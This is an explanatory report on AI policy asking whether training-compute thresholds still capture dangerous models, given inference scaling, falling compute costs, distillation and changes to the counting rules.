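Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made the best-known case that inference undermines training thresholds. It first appeared in February 2025, when Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach. The steps are:

1. Extra inference compute can stand in for extra pretraining compute.
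2. The gains continue over several orders of magnitude of inference.
3. A user can concentrate the inference on a few important tasks, so a very large increase is affordable.
4. A training threshold ignores inference.
5. So a model below the threshold can perform like one above it.

For the first step, Ord draws on research from 2021 and 2023 which found that ten times as much inference often helped as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. This gives a rule of thumb, where C is pretraining compute and m is the factor by which the user increases inference:

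log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀ C + 0.7 × log₁₀ m

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would match one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. It would need about 27 times the usual inference to match a model at the EU threshold and about 720 times to match one at California's.

DeepSeek's V4 models provide a more recent check on this rule. V4-Flash had about a quarter of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, so it should need roughly seven times as much inference to match Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a larger thinking budget, Flash achieved results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks but stayed behind on tests of knowledge and on the most difficult agent tasks. Inference can therefore replace training for some abilities, but a single exchange rate for a whole model is misleading.

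The evidence for the second step was weaker when Ord wrote. OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, and performance had not levelled off. But the two models also differed in training, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of inference compute. Ord acknowledged that many techniques of the time stopped helping well before compute had increased that much.

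#### Inference during training

The argument concerns inference after deployment. Developers also run models for a long time to produce training data, including the reasoning traces used in distillation, and a threshold applies quite differently to this use of inference.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the system a stronger player. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle over 29 million games. The finished system was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. The network had learned to do much of what the search did, but searching during play still added about 2,100 points.

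Ord thinks similar cycles might greatly improve language models, but noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly succeeded. If one did, the compute would count as training compute under the AI Act, except where the exemptions for public data and parent models applied. Ord worries about secrecy. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so a company could improve a model this way and use it internally without outsiders knowing how capable it had become.

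By October, Ord's conclusion was also milder. He argued that inference scaling "complicates" the thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean regulators should abandon them, because heavily trained models benefit from it too and will probably remain the most capable.

### Plateaus and tasks without a checker

The most systematic measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than usual on five tests. When a run became too long for a model to process at once, the scaffolding replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers.

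| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
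| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large and rose by less than a factor of two. Performance on HealthBench did plateau, at least with this scaffolding, because the models gained almost nothing from 625 times as many tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones generally kept improving, although the researchers used only 12 problems.

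Models often left a larger budget unused. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than 90% of unsuccessful runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Ord's 10,000-fold increase would not help a model that repeats itself in this way.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested how much feedback helps, by having the software report whether each submission was correct in half of the runs. Repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because the researchers credited a run if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. The largest fall was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

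The effect of splitting the budget across several runs also depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs scored 61% and one long run scored 42%, assuming someone could pick out the successful short run. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs because its hard problems need sustained work.

Dangerous tasks also differ in how quickly an answer can be checked. A computer attack shows quickly whether an exploit works, so a model can try, fail and correct itself without human help. Checking a method of producing a pathogen may take weeks of laboratory work. Inference scaling should therefore increase cyber risk sooner than biological risk, although none of these experiments measured biological tasks.

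### Cyber capability and the token budget

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from their private hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from larger budgets, while models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Irregular found the same pattern on its own tasks, so the result is less likely to depend on AISI's particular tests.

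McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed the AISI data for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Success was still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten, so the scores are lower limits on what the models could do.

Time horizon is another measure of the effect. It is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The upper figure is an extrapolation, since AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Progress over the past year also looks faster with the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

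The result most relevant to thresholds comes from outside AISI. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions, and capped the cost of each attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. At the higher cap, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (76.2%) and came within eight points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (94.1%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, a quarter of the EU threshold, and anyone can download it.

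V4-Flash made about 145 tool calls per challenge, seven times as many as GPT-5.5, so it was making up for weaker individual steps by taking more of them. Refusals also affected the comparison, because V4-Flash refused no challenges while Claude Fable 5 refused all of them and received a zero that doesn't measure its ability. Cybench is also easy by the standards of late 2026, and a model that nearly matches the leaders on it may fall well short on a defended network.

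Kassianik and colleagues tested the same model on defence, using questions from a simulated security investigation in which it had to find evidence of an attack in computer logs. Doubling the spending limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The stronger models on this test chose their searches better and made fewer of them.

### Cost as a limit

If a model's success rate rises with the logarithm of its token budget, each gain of the same size requires multiplying the budget by the same factor. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. On the same trend, gaining another 25 percentage points would take 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion.

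That is not a severe limit, because tokens are inexpensive. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average rate, 1.25 billion tokens would cost about $250. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With $10 attempts and a 5% success rate, each success costs $200, which would deter few attackers with a valuable target.

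The cost of inference limits wide use much more than it limits a single attack. Ord points out that a company that needs 100 times as much inference for each task can run only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. This would slow an operation that depends on millions of copies, such as mass fraud, but would hardly affect someone who needs to solve one difficult problem. The limit also weakens over time because the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, as Epoch AI notes in its reply to Ord.

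Longer tasks do become expensive. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows nearly in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. At the rate above, a week-long task would therefore cost hundreds of dollars or more, whether or not the agent succeeds.

### Why no training measure captures this

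When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the models' weights, training FLOP, parameter counts and pretraining loss stayed the same. Pretraining loss does not depend even on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Any measure of training gives a model one value, while its capability varies with the token budget, the tools and the scaffolding. The user often chooses all three, and with an open-weight model may do so years after release.

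A regulator could try to allow for this by lowering the threshold on the assumption that every model will receive a large token budget, but models differ in how well they use extra tokens, and training compute doesn't determine how well. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning under a fixed limit on answer length can improve accuracy within the limit while reducing the benefit of allowing more tokens later. Most of those experiments used a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect holds, two models with identical training compute could look equally capable on short answers but differ greatly on long ones.

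Inference-time compute is less of a problem for a threshold that only has to rank models of the same period. If everyone has a similar inference budget, more inference improves the strongest models too, and AISI finds that newer models generally gain more from it. The ranking fails when budgets differ, as when a determined user runs a small model for days and most people run a large one for seconds. If the threshold counted that inference compute, the total would depend on each user's behaviour as well as on the model. Ord objects that the law would then have to regulate dangerous uses, when the thresholds were meant to identify dangerous objects.

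## How well training compute still predicts capability

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people overestimate how much computation the company uses to train its models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less, according to a summary of his statement by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A model trained with less than that amount is not a frontier model under California's law, however capable it is, and New York's law will use the same threshold.

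McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for large developers. If the disclosure is accurate, it is evidence against the main premise of compute thresholds, that dangerous capability rises with training compute, though the evidence is less clear than it first appears.

### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether the company counted synthetic data, discarded attempts, or the training of a large model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one.

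The word "most" also allows for the strongest models to be above 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more, and that Opus 5.5 probably did. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the same forum, estimates that Mythos used about 10^27 FLOP, assuming a cluster equivalent to 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for three months at 40% of the cluster's peak speed of 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

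Such estimates can be badly wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, but concluded from the disclosure that several of them were probably below 10^26. If so, the guess was at least three times too high for those models, even though Nesov follows chip supplies and prices closely. This casts doubt on the premise that outsiders can check a developer's figure.

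Anthropic has had plenty of compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, less than 1% of that quarter's spending. But companies also need compute to serve customers, run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

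A company's total compute may still matter a great deal even if the size of any one training run matters less. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, takes roughly this view in a post summarised by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. This forecast depends on better algorithms continuing to make up for the compute that a developer doesn't use.

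Anthropic's expectations, or at least its wording, were different in early 2025. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick, whom Simon Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, and that the company expected its later models to be far larger. Many of those later models may well have been larger but still below 10^26 FLOP.

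### How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

Kaplan attributes the low totals to algorithmic progress, which researchers usually measure as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published the standard estimate in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold fall per year (1.8 to 6.3).

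Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tested ability instead. No single test covers the whole period, because old models score near zero on new tests and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. The researchers therefore fitted one scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI uses the same method, with a different scale and newer data, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

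The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability improves with extra compute when methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. Among models that set new records for capability, b rose by 0.297 per year. For a fixed capability, ln F therefore falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, per year, so the required compute falls by a factor of about six each year.

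This result is sensitive to k. The estimated yearly fall is fivefold for the first Llama family, fourfold for the second and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust the last figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. They excluded distilled models, so the estimate leaves out savings from learning from a stronger model.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold per year. The effect on a fixed threshold is large at any of these rates:

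| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | FLOP needed two years later to match a model trained with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9-fold | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Highest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 |

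All these figures assume that past rates continue, and they may be too low for 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly rate also assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that this assumption fails for the most important improvements.

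Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Starting from this estimate, other researchers trained small models with and without particular improvements, such as newer optimizers and ways of encoding word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Together, the tested improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type of language model. This was less than the factor of 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings, because some improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for sparsity, better data and better tokenizers still left the total below a factor of 100.

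Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from improvements that help more as compute grows. The largest is the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. In the experiments, transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold reduction in compute. Balancing parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend contributes a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that do not depend on scale contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold, or roughly 2.1-fold per year.

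The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Even the 2023 figure is nearly three orders of magnitude below the EU threshold, and the study does not cover reasoning models. But the direction of the result is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that the savings from sparse models also grew with compute.

A compute threshold is somewhat more durable because new methods benefit small developers less than large ones. Capability therefore reaches small developers more slowly than the progress of the largest models suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at around 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved only about twentyfold over the decade, less than hardware did.

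Scale dependence also changes which rate of algorithmic progress a regulator should use. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to be about three times as efficient. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from the first kind of calculation.

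A regulator wants to know how little compute a developer now needs to match an older model that was already dangerous. Scale-dependent methods help less at the older model's level of ability, so a company's headline rate will overstate how quickly the threshold goes out of date. The difference is small with Davidson's numbers, but it would be larger over several years of rapid growth in compute.

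### Compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Capability follows training compute fairly well over a wide range. Ho and colleagues found that it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Their coefficient is 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units, on their capability scale. If methods stay the same, going from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP adds about 1.5 units. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, released more than two years apart, differ by about 1.05 units.

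However, compute growth accounts for only about half of recent progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold per year, which on this slope would add 0.27 units per year. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units per year.

Among models from the same year, differences in methods can outweigh differences in compute. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, a gap that a 3.3-fold difference in compute could explain by itself. A year's improvement in methods added about 0.3 units, enough to offset a sixfold disadvantage in compute. Twice as much compute would therefore be only weak evidence that one leading developer's model was better than another's.

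Three models from early 2025 show how ranking by training compute can fail. OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model. Yet Ho and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22 and o3-mini at 2.29. The two higher-scoring models were using long reasoning, so part of their lead came from inference-time compute.

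The same test cannot be run properly for 2026 because the leading companies keep the compute of individual models secret. Anthropic has published capability scores from its internal version of the Epoch index, on which Fable 5 scored 169.9 and Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4, 机器之心 reports. Without matching compute figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of that gain came from better methods. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, which would mean that its compute also rose.

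The relationship between training compute and capability has also changed over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Regulators who set a threshold based on earlier models would have underestimated what the same compute could produce afterwards.

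#### Models above each threshold

Public data suggest that many models exceed 10^25 FLOP and few exceed 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B passed the 10^25 threshold in 2024, Kimi K3 very probably did so in 2026, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon follow. Grok 4 reportedly exceeds 10^26, and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may too. No open-weight model with a published size and token count comes near 10^26.

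Erben and colleagues wanted a threshold that would select 10 to 20 models. The lower threshold probably selects too many. The higher one may select few enough, but Anthropic's disclosure makes it doubtful that it would select the right ones.

### Dangerous abilities at similar compute

The Epoch index measures general ability, and Ho and colleagues say its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A model's danger also depends on what its developer trained it on, which can differ greatly between models with the same FLOP count.

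Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. To limit misuse, the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. A developer can make such a change without altering total compute by training on other text instead, so a compute threshold would treat both versions alike.

The filtering had a modest effect, though. The previous model scored 33% on the same test, so the filtered version kept most of the improvement. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and at working through long problems, which it can learn from harmless data. This partly supports the premise, because where a dangerous ability comes from general ability, improving a model overall also tends to make it more dangerous.

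That argument doesn't apply to specialised biological models. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences may help someone design a pathogen even if it can't hold a conversation or write a program. MegaSyn, the repurposed drug-discovery program, needed little compute. The revoked American executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

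Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 would be a poor way to cover these models, because even a very small language model can exceed that figure if it trains on enough text. The EU's systemic-risk rules and California's frontier rules have no separate threshold for biological data. They apply to models with broad abilities, so a purely biological model would normally fall outside them whatever its compute.

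### The best models and the dangerous ones

Sara Hooker made the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time and that more compute does not always bring more risk. She also objects that thresholds leave out capability that comes from how people use a model.

The evidence since then supports Hooker on each of these points. By most estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year. GPT-4.5 scored below smaller models released around the same time, and letting a model reason for longer improves its results without further training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly regards it as an unproven assumption that the EU threshold separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones.

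Defenders reply that a first filter doesn't need a close relationship between compute and capability, as long as it usually selects the models that most need examination. *Beyond Training* accepts compute thresholds as a useful way to find potentially capable models, but not as a means of governing them after training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends that compute "should set a floor, not a ceiling", so a large compute total can place a system in a stricter tier, but a small one can't exempt it if tests reveal dangerous abilities.

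*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold spares low-risk training runs from unnecessary regulation. This holds only if runs below the threshold are low-risk. The filter argument doesn't establish that, because it rests on the claim that the best models use the most compute, not on the claim that dangerous models do.

The first claim, which compares models of the same period, still holds approximately. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP will not compete with the leaders, and no small distilled model has overtaken the strongest models of its time. McCandlish's disclosure is consistent with this claim. If Anthropic's best models took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and most other models took far less, compute would still identify Anthropic's models as worth examining, but a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss them. Compute becomes unreliable for ranking the leaders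 against one another, which is what a fixed threshold in the middle of that group requires.

The second claim, about a fixed level of ability, gets weaker every year. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack remains dangerous after newer models surpass it, unless defences have improved. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, pretrained with a quarter of the EU's compute threshold, came within eight points of GPT-5.5 on a set of hacking challenges when given a large enough budget for each attempt.

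The first claim can still make a threshold useful, because it gives regulators warning of dangerous abilities. Suppose such an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to reproduce it falls 2.7-fold a year, developers will be able to do so with 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, after about 28 months. If it falls sixfold a year, they will need about 15 months. Distillation or heavy use of inference could shorten the interval further. A regulator who tests the largest models would have that interval to prepare before the ability appeared in models below the threshold.

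## Changing what is counted or where the line is drawn

If compute remains the trigger for regulation, any change to the rule should bring capable models like DeepSeek-V4-Flash above the threshold without covering hundreds of harmless ones. Regulators could count more of the compute that goes into a model, move the threshold, or add rules for inference.

### Counting more of the work

Counting more of the compute used to develop a model is mainly a response to distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count all the compute used in a project, including for training a teacher model, producing data, and training versions they later discard. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had recommended excluding discarded versions. Casper and colleagues reply that developers could then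 shift much of their work into exempt categories.

The proposal has two exemptions. Developers wouldn't count the compute behind open models and data they get free from others, because nobody can reliably trace it and everyone already has access to those models and data. They also wouldn't count compute used only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Each developer would file an itemised report for auditors, with reasonable estimates where exact figures are missing.

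DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model is a useful test case. The company made it by training Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-32B on outputs from R1, which DeepSeek had built on V3's base model.

| Counting rule | Qwen base model | Teacher's pretraining | Samples and fine-tuning | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Counted | Excluded | Counted | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Casper and colleagues, student made by DeepSeek | Exempt | Counted | Counted | 3.3 × 10^24 |
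| Casper and colleagues, same student made by another company from R1's public weights | Exempt | Exempt | Counted | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Everything | Counted | Counted | Counted | 6.8 × 10^24 |

The first two rules count different things but give almost the same total. Under the third, the count for an identical student model is more than a thousand times lower because a different company made it. None of the totals reaches 10^25 FLOP.

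Adding a teacher model's compute to its student's can also count the same training run twice. Casper and colleagues complain that DeepSeek improved V3 with data from R1 but left R1's training out of V3's published cost of less than $6 million. But R1 was itself built from V3's base model, so adding R1's total compute to V3's would count the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining twice. A regulator would need a rule that counts each run only once.

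Several students may share a teacher, as Meta's smaller Llama 4 models did. Dividing the teacher's compute among them would reward companies for making more students. If the teacher was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, dividing that among five students adds only 7.6 × 10^24 to each, which is below the EU threshold. Counting the teacher's compute in full for every student avoids this, but then all 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP count toward even a student with one billion parameters, which is too small to learn most of what the teacher can do.

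When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the student's developer usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train it. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on market prices. But if Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on answers from GPT-4o, as American agencies allege, a full count would add all of GPT-4o's training compute to K2's 3 × 10^24 FLOP, even if those answers were a tiny share of K2's data. Moonshot would also have to admit to the copying in its own report. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests getting the information from the teacher's developer instead, through a channel for companies to report suspected distillation of their models to a government agency and to one another.

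Public synthetic data is easier to deal with, at least in part. The EU exempts it from the compute count, so a developer can lower its count by publishing its own synthetic data. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting an open resource if the same developer released it within about six months before the new project began, though a developer could avoid this by waiting longer to start the project. A rule like this would not help with V3's pretraining data, in which answers from OpenAI's models were scattered across ordinary web pages.

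If more kinds of compute are counted, the largest addition is usually the compute used to train the teacher model. Even for phi-4, an extreme case, generating training data took only about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. A reward model the same size as the model being trained adds about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it scores, on top of the 8 to 10 that reinforcement learning already takes.

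Counting research and discarded versions could add far more compute, depending on when a project is considered to begin. At the 2024 rental price, 1% of Anthropic's estimated compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting that much shared research compute toward any Claude model would put the model above California's threshold, regardless of how much compute its final training run used. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research will remain a grey area.

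They also want a separate cost threshold, because a developer can pay people to write training data, which is expensive but uses no compute. Exceeding either threshold would be enough. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, so a developer could have avoided coverage by staying under either one.

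### Special thresholds for reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two simpler ways to handle distillation, neither of which requires adding up the compute used to train every model that a distilled model derives from. One is to cover a student model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold. The other is to divide the threshold by ten for any model that relies on distillation or similar methods, which would lower the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP for those models. The factor of ten comes from older experiments in which the savings varied widely. In one, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, while in another the saving was 98%.

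The first remedy would miss DeepSeek's student because its teacher took only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. The second would cover the student, but also the version of Qwen2.5-32B that other researchers fine-tuned on just 920 of R1's solutions, because training the base model alone took more than 10^24 FLOP. The compute for that fine-tuning would cost about $6 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, so almost anyone could make a covered model.

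A minimum cost for training the student model itself, like the $5 million in New York's 2025 bill, would exempt the hobbyist. It would also exempt DeepSeek, because fine-tuning its student cost less than $2,000 at the same price.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count the compute used for ordinary fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the compute used in the original training. They derived this threshold from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, under which lowering the loss by 2% takes about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). They consider 2% the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from noise. The rule would spare regulators from tracking tens of thousands of modified Llama models.

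This approach works badly for reasoning models, which can improve greatly without a matching fall in loss. R1's post-training, which used 5.5% as much compute as its pretraining by DeepSeek's figures, would not count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining ended 3% short of the EU threshold, and the model would stay below the threshold even if post-training added 14%. The EU's cumulative count handles that case better.

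Pistillo and Villalobos also consider model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of training compute, and suggest an EU threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. With separate thresholds for distilled, expanded and ordinary models, a regulator would have to know how a company made a model before knowing which threshold applied.

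### Multipliers for better methods

Wider counting doesn't help with sparse models or better training methods, because the operations they save never take place. Effective compute does address them. If C is training compute and m the efficiency factor, a rule with threshold T would apply when:

C × m > T

If all developers use the same m, this is equivalent to lowering the threshold to T/m, so the choice of m determines which models the rule covers. Suppose V4-Flash's methods are one year ahead of those for which the EU set its threshold. At threefold yearly progress, the lowest estimate in *The Closing Window*, V4-Flash counts as 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the EU threshold. At sixfold, it counts as 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds that threshold. At sixtyfold, the highest estimate, it counts as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and exceeds California's threshold as well.

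A separate factor for each developer would be more accurate. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although the company can't see their data. If that is right, a common factor would count Claude models too low and others too high. But a developer that reports its own factor has a reason to choose a small one. To check that factor, a regulator would have to train a comparison model with older methods, and near 10^25 FLOP that could cost as much as training a leading model.

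Outsiders have trouble estimating even the raw number of operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, first assumed that Anthropic had trained its Opus 4 models with 8-bit arithmetic, then guessed 16-bit after McCandlish's disclosure. Older Nvidia chips perform about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, and Nvidia's Rubin chips about 4.4 times as many. Someone who knows only the number of chips and the running time could therefore be wrong by the same factor for that chip, before applying any multiplier.

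### The proposal for 10^25

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, proposes a lower threshold for the United States with no multiplier. It would apply to developers of models that need more than 10^25 FLOP, if they also meet a criterion for revenue or research spending. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

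McCandlish says Anthropic supported the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law as a starting point. According to McCandlish, relying on that threshold alone left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside the rules. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

By October a draft bill was circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that Politico had obtained the confidential text. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold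 Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, and that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

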